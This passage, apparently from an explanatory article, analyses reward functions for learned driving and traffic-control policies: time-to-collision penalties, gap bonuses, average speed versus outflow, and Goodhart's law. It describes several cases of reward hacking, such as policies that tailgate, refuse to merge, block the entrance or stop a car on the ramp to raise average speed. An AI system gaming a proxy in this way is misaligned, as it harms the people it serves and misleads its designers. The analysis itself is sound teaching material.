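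This is a deduction from the formula. Ibork and colleagues measured speed, collisions, comfort, queues and successful merges, but not following distances. Their settings also include a one-second time-gap offset, which may keep the cars further apart.

A continuous penalty has no threshold for the policy to stay above, but it does not necessarily discourage tailgating. In *LA-RL*, Shu, Xu and colleagues (2025) use a penalty proportional to 1/TTC for motorway driving. They argue that penalising only the crash leads either to erratic exploration until the crash happens or to excessive caution. Since 1/TTC is the closing speed divided by the gap, the penalty falls to zero when the speeds match, however small the gap.

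Ignoring discounting, if the penalty is c/TTC per second, the total for closing in from 40 metres to 5 is c × ln(40/5), or about 2.1c. The total is the same however long the approach takes, because a slower approach incurs a smaller penalty for longer. Following at a steady 5 metres then adds no penalty. Shu and colleagues add penalties proportional to one over the distance, which do discourage staying close. They also add a separate planner, which calculates which manoeuvres are safe and restricts the car to those.

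*Automated vehicle's behavior decision making using deep reinforcement learning* (2018) tested a reward of h × v − d at ordinary steps, where h is the desired time headway, v the speed and d the distance to the car ahead, and subtracted 100 points for a collision. The trained cars always accelerated until they hit the car in front. The paper suggests that the difference in scale between the rewards and the penalties may be the cause, but the formula, as printed, has a simpler fault. It gives zero at the desired headway and a positive reward for anything closer. With a desired headway of 1.5 seconds, a car travelling at 30 m/s, 5 metres behind the next, would earn 40 points per step, so three steps would more than offset the collision penalty. The original Flow reward, described by Gilbert and colleagues, avoids this by only subtracting points, for headways below one second.

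### Hanging back and refusing to merge

A bonus for large gaps has the opposite effect on the policy. *Energy-Efficient Autonomous Driving Using Cognitive Driver Behavioral Models and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) includes a term worth +1 when the car ahead is "far", 0 when its distance is "nominal" and −1 when it is "close". A car gains nothing by dropping back further once it is far away, so this is milder than rewarding every extra metre, but it still rewards the policy at each step for trailing behind. In busy traffic, other drivers would move into the space and the car would have to drop back again. This behaviour is again inferred from the reward, and whether a policy would show it depends on the weight of the speed term.

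Penalising closeness to cars in the next lane may teach a policy not to merge. *Z-Merge* subtracts 12/D when the distance D to the leader or follower in the target lane is 12 metres or less. The penalty is 1 point at 12 metres and 2 points at 6 metres, while the penalty for a collision is 1 point. The reward then compresses each term so that none dominates. This narrows the difference between the penalties but keeps their order, so the reward as printed penalises one step within 12 metres of either car at least as much as a collision.

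In dense traffic a merging car can hardly avoid the penalty. Ibork and colleagues feed 3,600 vehicles per hour into each motorway lane, or one per second. At 23 m/s, about the average speed they report for their method, the cars in a lane are 23 metres apart, measured front to front, so a car that merges exactly halfway between two others is 11.5 metres from each. A car could avoid the penalty by waiting on the ramp, so another term penalises cars that linger near the end of the ramp's acceleration lane. That term was evidently strong enough, because over 90 per cent of the ramp vehicles merged when the policy controlled 60 per cent of the traffic.

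The same experiment does show what a low collision rate can hide. Ibork and colleagues compared their method with three others, one of which only adjusted gaps and never changed lanes. These are the results with 60 per cent of the vehicles under control:

| Method | Cars that collided | Successful merges | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Z-Merge* | 2.66% | 93% | 23.3 m/s |
| Lane changes only | 2.14% | 90% | 18.1 m/s |
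| Gap adjustment only | 0.07% | 59% | 9.1 m/s |
| Both, with local information | 6.21% | 83% | 22.4 m/s |

The gap-adjusting method performs best by a wide margin if collisions are the only measure. But about two in five ramp vehicles failed to merge, and queues grew as more cars used the method, because cars that opened gaps forced the traffic behind them to slow down. A policy that learned to refuse to change lanes could produce similar numbers, although that is not what happened here, since these cars had no option of changing lanes.

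### The car behind

*Z-Merge* calculates TTC only to the car ahead. Suppose a learned car is travelling at the same speed as a driver 15 metres behind it. The learned car brakes at 4.5 m/s² to keep its TTC to the car ahead up, and the driver behind takes two seconds to notice. By then the gap between them has shrunk to 6 metres, and the driver's TTC to the learned car is 0.67 seconds. The learned car gets no TTC penalty for this. If the simulated drivers always brake in time, it gets no collision penalty either.

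The claim that a policy would learn to shift risk backwards in this way is a deduction. Lu and colleagues did see a car driven by a learned policy slow down in an intersection and get hit from behind, but their reward measured the distance to the nearest vehicle on any side.

A reward can include the distance to the car behind. *Control Regularization for Reduced Variance Reinforcement Learning* (2019) used recordings of cars driving in a line on a public road to train a controller for the fourth car of five. Its reward penalised gaps of less than 10 metres to the car ahead or behind, in inverse proportion to the gap. Selim, Cipriani and Johansson (2026), in *Beyond Policy Support*, calculated TTC against every moving and stationary object that the recording car had tracked.

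Checking every vehicle helps only if the TTC formula works for each vehicle's direction of travel. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* takes the smallest TTC over all nearby road users, but defines the closing speed as the difference between the two speeds, multiplied by the cosine of an angle, apparently the angle between their headings. If two cars approach head-on at equal speeds, the closing speed is zero, so the TTC is practically infinite and there is no penalty. A faster car coming up from behind gives a negative closing speed and also no penalty. The software may handle these cases differently from the printed formula.

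### Multiplying progress by a TTC factor

Selim and colleagues trained a driving policy offline, using only a fixed set of about 745,000 recorded driving segments from the nuPlan dataset. Their reward multiplies progress along the route by factors for TTC, speed, lane position, direction of travel, comfort and staying on the road, rather than subtracting a large TTC penalty. Most factors range from 0.1 to 1. The TTC factor varies only when TTC is between 0.5 and 3.0 seconds.

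Multiplying progress by the TTC factor removes the incentive to hang back for its own sake, because a parked car makes no progress and so receives zero. But the product cannot be negative, so a car that makes progress with a dangerously short TTC would still receive some reward. Selim and colleagues therefore subtract a further penalty when TTC falls below 0.95 seconds, and replace the total for a 3.2-second segment of driving with −5 if it contains a collision. Tailgating at matched speed still goes unpenalized, because the TTC factor is then at its maximum.

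Selim and colleagues did not test the TTC factor separately. Their policy had the best overall score on InterPlan, a benchmark of difficult encounters, and did best in heavy traffic and with jaywalkers. In scenes where the car has to nudge around an obstacle, it scored 51.8, against 73.0 for the best competitor. Too much caution near stationary objects would produce this pattern, but several other parts of the method might also produce it.

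### A measure that assumes the worst

*Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) replaces simple TTC and headway terms with a more elaborate measure of risk. For cars in the same lane, it adapts Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for safe distances under worst-case assumptions. The desired clearance is the distance the following car would need if the leader braked at 8 m/s² while the follower accelerated at 6 m/s² for a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and then braked at 4 m/s². For two cars both at 6 m/s, this comes to about 7.4 metres. TTC is infinite when the speeds are equal, so this measure detects tailgating that TTC does not.

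The penalty is highest at contact and falls smoothly to almost zero beyond the desired clearance. A second penalty works the same way with fixed clearances of 2 metres lengthwise and 0.5 metres sideways. For vehicles whose paths cross, the reward uses a two-dimensional TTC. Each vehicle is represented as a circle, and the TTC is the time until the circles touch, found by solving a quadratic equation. The penalty is 0 at a TTC of 7 seconds or more, about 0.3 at 3.5 seconds, and 1 at 0.7 seconds or less.

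They tested the reward in CARLA at intersections without traffic lights. The policy received camera images and laser scans, and chose a target speed and a position within the lane. It trained at seven intersections and was tested at three others. The table below compares this reward with a version that drops the risk term but keeps the penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. Each cell gives the share of drives, first without the risk term and then with it.

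| Traffic density | Collision | Left the road | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.5% → 19.6% | 0.2% → 7.3% | 64.0% → 73.1% |
| 0.75 | 53.9% → 30.5% | 0.1% → 8.9% | 45.5% → 60.6% |
| 1.0 | 62.7% → 38.8% | 0.0% → 12.8% | 36.3% → 48.4% |

Abouelazm and colleagues report a headline 21 per cent reduction in collisions, which matches the average fall in percentage points. Relative to the earlier rate, the fall is about 42 per cent. But for every 21 drives that no longer ended in a collision, nearly 10 more ended off the road. They call this a necessary trade-off. The policy may have learned to escape the risk penalty by moving sideways, a new kind of failure that would not show up in a collision count.

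Although running out of time carried no penalty, hardly any drives timed out, and the policy's average speed rose slightly in light traffic and fell slightly in heavy traffic. This is decent evidence that a dense risk term can prevent crashes without stopping the car, at least for a policy that crashes a lot. The experiment had no version with an ordinary TTC penalty, so it doesn't show that the extra complexity was necessary.

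### What the policy attends to

*Reward-Conditioned Attention* examined how such terms change the inside of a policy. It compared policies with the same neural network, training data and random seed but different rewards. The simplest reward penalised only collisions, leaving the road and running red lights. The next added terms for following the route and making progress. The most complete added the TTC penalty described earlier and terms for comfort and the speed limit.

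The network assigns each of its 280 inputs an attention weight, and the weights add up to 1. Inputs describing the planned route received 33.5 per cent of the attention with the navigation reward and 16.4 per cent with the fullest reward, while the share for other road users rose from 4.2 to 5.6 per cent. Even during calm phases, the policy with the TTC term gave other road users more attention in 16 of 26 scenes, by an average of 151 per cent across those 16. In the other ten, it gave them the same or less attention.

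The study calls this a "vigilance prior", a habit of watching others before any danger appears. TTC may well be the cause, but the study added the comfort and speed terms at the same time, so the comparison cannot isolate its effect. The study also defines calm as a TTC above 2.4 seconds, so tailgating at matched speed would count as calm.

More attention did not clearly make the driving safer. Both policies scored about 97 per cent for accuracy on the full validation set, and the difference between them was smaller than the variation between training runs. In the 50 scenes chosen for the attention analysis, the policy trained with the fullest reward had eight drives end early because it collided or left the road, while the policy trained with the navigation reward had none.

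### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

Some learned controllers with gap terms in their rewards have driven cars on a public motorway. In November 2022, a group of universities called the CIRCLES consortium put 100 partly automated cars into the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 near Nashville to smooth out stop-and-go waves. The cars drove on five days, and almost 300 roadside cameras covered the test stretch. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe the whole experiment in *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles*. Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024) cover the learned controllers in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* and call the experiment the largest of its kind up to 2023. The team also tried controllers derived from mathematical models, according to *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023).

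Lichtlé and colleagues developed their fuel-saving controller for this stretch of road. With the weights filled in, its reward at each step is

r = −0.06 E − 0.02 a² − 0.6 g − 0.005 s/v.

Here E is the average rate of fuel use of the car and the 24 behind it, a is the acceleration, and g is 1 if the gap is outside its permitted range and 0 otherwise.

Stopping scores well on the fuel term because that term measures fuel per second, while the goal is to use less fuel for the same journey. A stationary car uses less fuel per second than a moving one, and so do the 24 cars stuck behind it. The acceleration term doesn't penalize stopping, since a stationary car doesn't accelerate. Neither does the headway term, which applies only above 1 m/s, presumably because dividing by a speed near zero would give enormous values. Only the gap limit discourages stopping. For a stopped car, the maximum gap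 is 120 metres, which a leader driving away at 20 m/s exceeds within six seconds.

The penalty for a gap outside the range is 0.6 points per step, compared with only 0.18 for the hardest braking the controller allows, 3 m/s². Within the range, the headway term weakly favors following more closely. At 30 m/s, increasing the headway from two seconds to the maximum of six adds a penalty of 0.02 points per step, the same as accelerating at 1 m/s².

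The reward has no collision term. A separate failsafe overrides the policy and brakes at 3 m/s² whenever TTC falls to six seconds, and another rule makes the car accelerate if the gap exceeds the upper limit. TTC is infinite when both cars travel at the same speed, so the failsafe calculates it with an exaggerated value for the car's own speed v, namely v × (1 + 4/30) + 1. At 30 m/s behind a car at the same speed, this gives a closing speed of 5 m/s and enforces a gap of at least 30 metres, the distance the car covers in a one-second reaction time. In the earlier example of cars 5 metres apart, the following car would have started braking long before the gap became that small.

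In simulation, the learned controllers smoothed most of the waves when they controlled 10 per cent of the traffic, and fewer at 4 per cent. Allowing lane changes weakened the effect further, because other drivers could cut into the gaps the controlled cars opened. Allowing them also gave the highest throughput of the settings with learned controllers, because the drivers who cut in used road that would otherwise have stayed empty.

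## Average speed and outflow as measures of traffic

The researchers who put a hundred controlled cars on Interstate 24 wanted to improve traffic for everyone on the road, but they did not control most of the cars. A reward for that goal must also depend on the other cars, so many designers use the average speed of the traffic, and some use its outflow.

The average speed of an episode is the mean speed of all the cars on the road at each time step, averaged over the time steps. Each time step has the same weight, however many cars are present. If one car is alone on the road at 30 m/s for half of an episode, and 50 others drive at 5 m/s for the other half, the average speed is 17.5 m/s, although 50 of the 51 cars never exceeded 5 m/s. Inflow is the number of cars that enter the road per hour, and outflow is the number that leave it per hour.

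### When speed and outflow agree

Some traffic experiments use a ring road, where no car enters or leaves. The number of cars is constant, so if they go faster, more of them pass any given point per hour.

On an open road with constant inflow, a higher average speed still means a higher outflow. Suppose a car enters an empty 1 km road every 5 seconds during a 1,000-second simulation. At 10 m/s each trip takes 100 seconds, so the 180 cars that entered in the first 900 seconds have left by the end. At 20 m/s each trip takes 50 seconds, and 190 cars have left. A designer could therefore reward higher speed, higher outflow or shorter travel time.

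Average speed and outflow can disagree when a policy can change how many cars enter the road. The number of cars passing a point per hour equals the traffic's density times its speed. At 20 cars per kilometre and 36 km/h, 720 cars pass per hour. At 8 cars per kilometre and 72 km/h, the speed is twice as high but only 576 cars pass per hour, a fifth fewer.

Average speed and outflow can diverge widely in the Intelligent Driver Model. With the model's typical settings and cars 5 metres long, steady traffic in one lane carries about 1,500 cars per hour at 5 m/s and about 2,440 at 20 m/s. At 29 m/s, just under the drivers' desired speed of 30 m/s, it carries only about 1,130, because drivers reach that speed only when the next car is almost 90 metres ahead. A policy that maximises average speed therefore does best on a nearly empty road.

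### Three rewards for one merge

Cui and colleagues tested whether a learned policy would exploit this. They simulated a single-lane main road that ran for 600 metres before a 200-metre ramp joined it, and for another 100 metres after the merge. The target inflow was 2,000 cars per hour on the main road and 200 on the ramp. Merging cars force others to brake, and the braking grows into stop-and-go waves. One car in ten on the main road was automated, and a single central policy set the accelerations of up to five of them at once. All the other cars followed the Intelligent Driver Model.

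This policy was trained with three rewards. The average-speed reward is the mean speed of all cars on the road at each time step, as a fraction of the maximum speed. The outflow reward is the number of cars that leave during the step. The original Flow reward, from a set of benchmark tasks for the Flow software, compares every car's speed with a desired speed and subtracts a penalty when a controlled car follows too closely.

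For each reward, the policy with the highest return from three training runs was evaluated in 100 simulations with different arrival times. The first row of the table gives the results with simulated human drivers only.

| Reward | Outflow (cars/h) | Inflow (cars/h) | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (human drivers) | 1,558 | 1,725 | 7.3 |
| Average speed | 1,379 | 1,408 | 19.3 |
| Original Flow reward | 1,725 | 1,769 | 19.0 |
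| Outflow | 1,804 | 1,865 | 16.2 |

The policy trained on average speed was the fastest, at more than two and a half times the speed of human traffic, but 11 per cent fewer cars got through than with no automated cars. The policy trained on outflow was 3 m/s slower than the one trained on average speed and got 31 per cent more cars through.

These differences are far larger than the variation between the 100 simulations. But each row describes one trained policy, so that variation comes only from arrival times and doesn't show how much retraining would change the numbers. This uncertainty matters more for the 5 per cent difference between the outflow reward and the Flow reward than for the gap between either of them and the average-speed reward.

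### How a slow car raises the average

The simulator inserts a new car only if there is room. When a controlled car slows down just after entering, the cars due to follow it cannot get in, and the cars ahead can speed up on a clear road. Cui and colleagues point out that the average speed leaves out the cars still waiting to enter.

Suppose nine cars are driving at 20 m/s and a tenth is driving at 2 m/s near the entrance, with 50 more waiting to enter behind it. The average speed on the road is 18.2 m/s, so a reward based on it penalizes the policy for its own slow car but not for the delay to the waiting cars. If the waiting cars were counted at a speed of zero, the average would be about 3 m/s.

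Over a 1,000-second simulation, the average-speed policy let in about 390 cars, compared with 480 under human driving and 520 under the outflow policy. Dividing outflow by speed gives a rough density of 60 cars per kilometre with human drivers, 31 with the outflow policy and 20 with the average-speed policy. Thinning out the traffic helped up to a point, but the average-speed policy thinned it so much that fewer cars entered than under human driving.

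Outflow is harder to raise in this way, because a car that never enters can never leave. Blocking the entrance eventually lowers the reward.

The Flow reward also counts only the cars on the road, yet its policy did not keep other cars off it, perhaps because of the reward's formula. Leaving aside the penalty for following closely, the formula takes the root-mean-square difference between the cars' speeds and the desired speed, divides it by the desired speed, and subtracts the result from 1. Because the differences are squared, one very slow car lowers the reward sharply. With a desired speed of 20 m/s, the nine fast cars and one crawling car score 0.72, while ten cars all driving at 16 m/s score 0.80. The average-speed reward ranks the first situation higher. Cui's team did not test this explanation, and the close-following penalty may have contributed as well.

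### When holding cars back is right

A car that slows down near the entrance is not necessarily gaming its reward. In *Optimizing Mixed Autonomy Traffic Flow With Decentralized Autonomous Vehicles and Multi-Agent RL* (2020), Vinitsky, Lichtlé and colleagues simulated a scaled-down version of the approach to the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge, where four lanes merge into two and then into one. With no controlled cars, outflow matches inflow up to about 2,300 cars per hour. Above about 2,500, the merges jam and outflow drops to around 1,550. The jam then clears only if inflow stays low for a long time.

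Traffic engineers deal with this by putting traffic lights ahead of the bottleneck. Vinitsky's team trained automated cars to do the same job by waiting before they entered it, with outflow as the reward. When 3,500 cars per hour arrived, outflow rose to about 1,800 cars per hour with 5 per cent of the cars automated. With 40 per cent automated and the fullest set of observations, it reached 2,034, which matched a controller using traffic lights.

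Traffic at the bridge looks much like traffic at Cui's merge, with automated cars driving slowly while a queue builds up behind them. But holding cars back raised the outflow at the bridge and lowered it at the merge.

Vinitsky and colleagues got these results with lane changes disabled. When they allowed lane changes, outflow fell sharply if few cars were automated, because human drivers moved into the lane that a waiting automated car had just opened and filled the bottleneck anyway.

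### The long road

Cui's team then moved to the much longer Interstate 696 merge, with the same requested inflow and up to 30 controlled cars. Training on outflow did badly there. The first two trained policies in the table controlled automated cars along the whole road, while the rest controlled them only inside a window around the merge.

| Policy | Reward | Outflow (cars/h) | Inflow (cars/h) | Average speed (m/s) |
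|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | None | 937 | 2,185 | 16.3 |
| Whole road | Outflow | 367 | 562 | 19.6 |
| Whole road | Flow | 638 | 1,165 | 15.0 |
| Window, trained from scratch | Outflow | 1,013 | 2,179 | 17.0 |
| Window, transferred | Outflow | 1,017 | 2,171 | 17.1 |
| Window, transferred | Flow | 928 | 2,182 | 16.1 |

Even with human drivers, outflow is less than half the inflow. This is mainly because the drive takes more than eight minutes, the simulation stops after less than seventeen, and cars still on the road at the end don't count toward outflow.

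The policy trained on outflow over the whole road looks like the average-speed policy from the small merge. It let in about a quarter of the human inflow and had the highest average speed in the table. But it scored very poorly on its own reward, so the result does not show that outflow can be gamed too. Human drivers got two and a half times as many cars out. Cui's team do not explain why so few cars entered. A car that has learned nothing useful and crawls near the entrance would block it under any reward.

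Checking how a policy scored on the reward it was trained with helps show whether the metric was wrong or the training failed. The average-speed policy scored higher on average speed than every alternative in its table, so the training worked and the metric was wrong. The outflow policy on the long road scored lower on outflow than other known policies, so the training failed and the metric may be fine. This test is possible only when a paper reports each policy's score on its training reward, and Knox and colleagues found that many papers do not.

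Cui and colleagues blame the noise from unrelated cars, the long delay before an exit, and the number of controlled cars. If each car could choose among only three accelerations, five cars would have 243 joint choices at each step and thirty would have about 200 trillion.

Discounting makes the delay a bigger problem. The discount factor was 0.99 per half-second step. On the small road, a car needs about 12 steps to drive the last 100 metres after the merge, so the reward for its exit keeps 89 per cent of its value when discounted back to the merge. Over the 620 or so steps on Interstate 696, it keeps only 0.2 per cent, so the discounted sum that the algorithm maximised hardly included the benefit of a good merge, even though undiscounted outflow did. A discount factor closer to 1 would restore that benefit but also include more noise from all the other cars.

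They avoided the problem by controlling less of the road. They drew a window around the merge, with road segments about as long as those in the small simulation, and let the automated cars outside it drive like humans. Inside it they used the policy they had trained on the small merge, with no further training. Outflow rose to 1,017, about 9 per cent above human traffic. A policy trained from scratch inside the window did about as well (1,013, not a statistically significant difference), so the window accounts for most of the improvement. The main advantage of reusing the small-merge policy was that it cut training time by up to 80 per cent.

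With the same window, the Flow reward gave 923 when trained from scratch and 928 with transfer, both slightly below human traffic. Once the task was small enough to learn, outflow was the better of the two rewards on this road too.

Yan and Wu (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Mixed Autonomy Intersections*, also found outflow easy to learn from on short roads. Their reward was the number of cars leaving the network at each step, minus 5 for every collision, with no reward shaping. A car at the speed limit covered the 100-metre lanes in about 15 steps. At crossings without traffic lights, the automated cars learned to let groups through from each direction in turn, much as traffic lights do, with larger groups from the busier road. With a third to a half of the cars automated, throughput came close to that of traffic lights tuned for each pattern of traffic.

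On a road network with two intersections, automating all the cars produced a lower outflow than automating a third of them. In principle, controlling more cars should not reduce outflow, and Yan and Wu attributed the drop to the difficulty of coordinating about 30 learning cars. They expected a reward shared by the whole network to become hard to learn from in larger networks, and suggested splitting it into local rewards.

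### Cars that leave before the reward arrives

A central policy needs communication between cars, so designers would prefer each car to act on what it can sense and learn from its own reward. In a single lane, though, considerate driving mostly helps the cars behind, which exit after the considerate car has stopped receiving rewards. That car is rewarded instead for the exits of cars ahead of it, which it could hardly influence.

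Vinitsky and colleagues show with a two-car example that this can also teach cars to stay put. If both cars enter the bottleneck, it jams and each gets 1 point. If one enters and the other waits, traffic flows and the shared reward is 2. If both wait, nobody gets anything. These are one car's points, with and without rewards after it has left:

| This car's choice | Other car goes | Other car waits |
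|---|---|---|
| Go, rewards continue after leaving | 1 | 2 |
| Wait, rewards continue after leaving | 2 | 0 |
| Go, rewards stop on leaving | 1 | 0 |
| Wait, rewards stop on leaving | 2 | 0 |

If a car keeps receiving rewards after it exits, it should go when the other car waits. If its rewards stop when it exits, waiting is never worse than going, and two cars that both wait have no reason to change. In their bridge simulation, Vinitsky's team removed this incentive to wait by returning every exiting car to the entrance during training, so that it could collect the reward. They turned this off for testing. Cars that act individually can therefore learn from outflow, but only if training keeps them in the simulation long enough.

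Cui's team instead changed the reward. They tried giving each car a reward equal to the average speed of all the traffic for as long as it was on the road. At the small merge, the outflow fell to 271 cars per hour, and even the average speed, which the reward was meant to raise, fell to 1.5 m/s. In the simulation, an automated car stopped and let the merging cars pass it at full speed.

The reward gave the car little reason to leave. If all the cars drive at speed v, each step earns v/V, where V is the maximum speed, and crossing a road of length L takes a number of steps proportional to L/v. Multiplying the two cancels v, so a car earns the same total however fast it crosses. If it can slow down while others keep the average speed up, it earns more by staying.

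Without discounting, a car that stayed on the road for the whole simulation at the measured average of 1.5 m/s would collect about twice as much reward as one that drove straight through. With the discount factor of 0.998 that Cui and colleagues used, driving through in fast traffic would have brought more reward. This fits their explanation that early in training, when no car drives well, a longer stay brings more reward and the policy gets trapped there.

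A bonus of 20 points for leaving the road raised the outflow from 271 to 1,745. A car that stops now misses the bonus. The bonus in effect rewards each car for its own share of the outflow as it leaves, so the car no longer has to stay on the road to receive that reward.

Replacing the shared speed with a penalty of 1 point per step, and no bonus, worked equally well (1,750). Those penalties add up to the car's travel time, so their total is an objective metric. In many driving tasks a time penalty would also reward crashing early, but here the simulator enforces safe driving.

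The best result, 1,797, came from a reward with 80 per cent weight on the time penalty and 20 per cent on the shared average speed, plus the exit bonus. This was only 1.4 per cent better than the time penalty plus the bonus. A similar mix without the bonus reached only 1,622, less than the time penalty alone. Cui's team warn that training was erratic and did not always reach these figures, so the small differences probably mean little.

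The information available to each car had a larger effect. With the same reward, outflow was 1,611 when cars sensed only their neighbours, and 1,791 when they also knew the distance to the junction, the position and speed of the next merging car, and the congestion ahead. A designer who saw only the first result might have wrongly blamed the reward for the lower outflow.

The success of the plain time penalty suggests that self-interested cars need not be bad for traffic. In *Self-Interest and Systemic Benefits*, Chen, Li and Zhang (2025) studied automated cars that each learned to change lanes to maximise only their own speed. They report that both automated and human-driven cars consistently ended up better off. Automated cars can follow more closely, so the two kinds of car need less road when they sort themselves into separate lanes, and both can use the freed space. A car rewarded for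 its own speed also loses reward by driving slowly at the entrance, unlike one rewarded for the average speed. But these cars learned only when to change lanes, so they had little opportunity to hold others up on purpose.

Rewards based on speed are still in use. *Partial Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe Multi-Agent Control* (2026) trains cars for motorway merging with a shared term that is called "traffic flow" but rewards driving at a desired speed. Another term penalises each car in proportion to the gap between its speed and its own desired speed. The reward also penalises idling, which should make the worst behaviour at Cui's merge less rewarding. Whether this penalty would keep the entrance open depends on whether cars that have not yet entered count as waiting.

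### What outflow leaves out

Traffic can have the same outflow at very different speeds. A road with 20 cars per kilometre moving at 36 km/h has an outflow of 720 cars per hour, and so does a road with 10 cars per kilometre moving at 72 km/h, but the cars on the second road cover the same distance in half the time. In light traffic, outflow can hardly rank policies. If 500 cars enter per hour and none gets stuck, 500 leave per hour, whether they drive at 10 m/s or 25 m/s. *Learning a Robust Multiagent Driving Policy for Traffic Congestion Reduction* (2021) criticises earlier work for evaluating policies mostly under the conditions they were trained in. A policy trained on outflow in heavy traffic could be needlessly slow on a quiet road, and this would not be visible in its outflow.

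Outflow also doesn't measure how long any one driver waits. Suppose one car leaves a main-road queue every two seconds while a single car waits on a side road. Letting that car in stops the main road for six seconds, so one car exits instead of three. A policy trained on outflow alone would keep the side-road driver waiting as long as the queue lasted. Cui's team mentioned minimising the longest delay as an alternative goal but did not pursue it.

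Islam and Li (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control*, measured this kind of neglect in a simulation of 18 intersections in Colorado Springs. They recorded the longest unbroken period during which the average wait on any one approach exceeded a minute. Under an earlier learned method with no fairness term, this period lasted between 270 and 437 seconds, depending on the share of automated cars. With ordinary traffic signals, it lasted the full 500 seconds measured.

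Their own reward function rewards a car for clearing its queue and penalizes it for variance in queue length across the eight approaches and for entering when conflicting traffic is close. With 90 per cent of the cars automated, the longest period of neglect fell to 139.5 seconds. They attribute the drop to the variance penalty. This is plausible, but the cars also received new information about conflicting traffic, so the comparison does not isolate the penalty's effect.

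Equal queues are also only a proxy for fairness. The variance in queue length is zero when every approach is equally jammed, and a lone driver on a quiet side road can wait indefinitely without creating a long queue. The reward term for clearing the agent's own queue has to cover both cases.

Outflow falls when a crash blocks the road, but it doesn't account for harm to the people in the cars. Yan and Wu therefore added their collision penalty, which makes one crash as bad as losing the exits of five cars. That is enough to discourage crashes in a simulation but far too low to reflect the harm of a real crash. Fuel use also needs its own measure, since stop-and-go traffic can have the same outflow as steady traffic. The fuel-saving controllers developed for Interstate 24 reduced the number of cars getting through, so a designer may have to choose between saving fuel and increasing outflow.

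Some recent studies report several measures. *Large-Scale Mixed-Traffic and Intersection Control using Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) evaluates its policies by throughput and by average waiting time, which it defines as the time cars spend motionless near an intersection. Waiting time captures some of the delays that throughput misses, but a car creeping forward at walking pace would not count as waiting.

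All of these measures can miss delays outside the simulated road. At the bridge, when 3,500 cars arrived per hour and 2,034 left, the number stuck on the approach or behind it grew by nearly 1,500 every hour, compared with about 1,950 without automated cars. If the queue reached back past an earlier junction, it would also hold up people who weren't going to the bridge, and measures taken at the exit would not include their delay. Yan and Wu's simulation deleted cars that could not enter because of congestion, so their waiting time was not recorded. Beyond the exit, cars released faster from one merge may just reach the next jam sooner.

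A designer can restore part of this by penalising queues directly. Ibork and colleagues subtract from the reward the base-10 logarithm of the combined queue length on the motorway before the merge and on the acceleration lane. If the queues are counted in cars, growth from 1 car to 10 adds 1 point to the penalty, and so does growth from 10 to 100. Each additional car therefore adds less as the queue gets longer. The eleventh car adds 0.04 points and the hundredth adds only 0.004.

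## Why a metric that tracks the goal stops tracking it under training

A designer usually rewards average speed because, in ordinary driving, journeys are short when average speed is high. The designer reasons that training raises average speed, so it should also shorten journeys. Data such as a thousand hours of motorway recordings could support the link between speed and journey time in ordinary driving.

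Those recordings are evidence only about driving similar to what they contain. The recorded drivers were trying to reach their destinations, and none of them parked on a ramp so that everyone else could go faster. Average speed varied from hour to hour mainly because the amount of traffic varied, which also changed journey times. A training algorithm can't reduce the amount of traffic, so it tries different behaviour and keeps whatever raises average speed, including things no recorded driver did. Under the new policy, higher average speed may no longer mean shorter journeys.

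Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities tend to break down once a government uses them for control. The usual term in reinforcement learning is reward hacking, which means raising the proxy reward through behaviour that worsens performance on the goal. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) cites several theoretical studies that treat reward hacking as a special case of Goodhart's law.

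### A car that stops on the ramp

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tests what happens to a flawed proxy as policies become more capable. In one task, built with the Flow software, cars merge from a ramp onto a motorway. The simulated human drivers follow the Intelligent Driver Model. The learned policy sets the acceleration of the automated cars based on their positions and speeds and those of the cars directly ahead and behind. The goal is short commutes with little acceleration, but the reward uses the average speed of all cars in place of commute time.

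In an experiment that used PPO to train neural network policies of many sizes, the small networks learned to merge, which slowed the motorway traffic slightly. The larger ones learned to stop the automated car on the ramp and leave it there. The motorway traffic no longer had to slow down for it, and since the cars on the motorway greatly outnumbered those on the ramp, the average speed rose. The average commute also got longer, because the people on the ramp were stuck.

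If one of ten cars merges from a ramp and all ten drive at 25 m/s, their average speed is 25 m/s. If that car stops on the ramp and the other nine drive at 30 m/s, the average is 27 m/s, so stopping the car earns a higher reward. On a 3-kilometre journey, merging gets every car there in 120 seconds. If the one car stays stopped, the other nine arrive after 100 seconds while it keeps waiting. Once its journey has lasted more than five minutes, the average commute is longer than 120 seconds, and each further minute adds 6 seconds to that average.

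Stopping one car can more easily increase the reward on a busy road. With ten cars, the other nine have to speed up from 25 to about 27.8 m/s to make up for the stopped one. With 50 cars, the other 49 only have to reach about 25.5 m/s.

Cui's average-speed policy kept cars out of the simulation, so the average did not include them. In this example, the stopped car is on the road and counts as zero, but the average still rises, so including every car in the average would not fully fix the problem. The original Flow reward, which squares each car's shortfall from the desired speed, would still favour merging here if that speed were 30 m/s.

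### Wrong weight, wrong concept, wrong scope

Pan and colleagues built nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulations: traffic, a pandemic, insulin dosing and a video game. They sorted the flaws into three kinds.

- **Wrong weight.** The reward measures the right things but gets their relative importance wrong. If the goal combines short commutes with low acceleration, to limit emissions, a reward that penalises acceleration too little has this flaw.
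- **Wrong concept.** The reward uses a different quantity to capture the same idea. Congestion can mean long commutes or low speeds, and the ramp task rewards one when the designer cares about the other.
- **Wrong scope.** The reward measures the right thing in only some of the places or times that matter. A city that monitors speed only on its motorways may push the congestion onto local streets.

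Several failures from the earlier sections fit this scheme. CARLA's original penalty of 0.00002 points for collision damage had the wrong weight. Time-to-collision is the wrong concept for a car that tailgates at matched speed. Average speed at Cui's merge had the wrong scope because it left out the cars waiting to enter. A designer can correct a weight by changing one number, but changing the weights will not fix a scope error, because the harm occurs outside what the metric measures.

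Three of the four traffic proxies went wrong as the networks grew:

| Traffic proxy | Flaw | Did the true reward fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Penalises acceleration too little | Weight | No |
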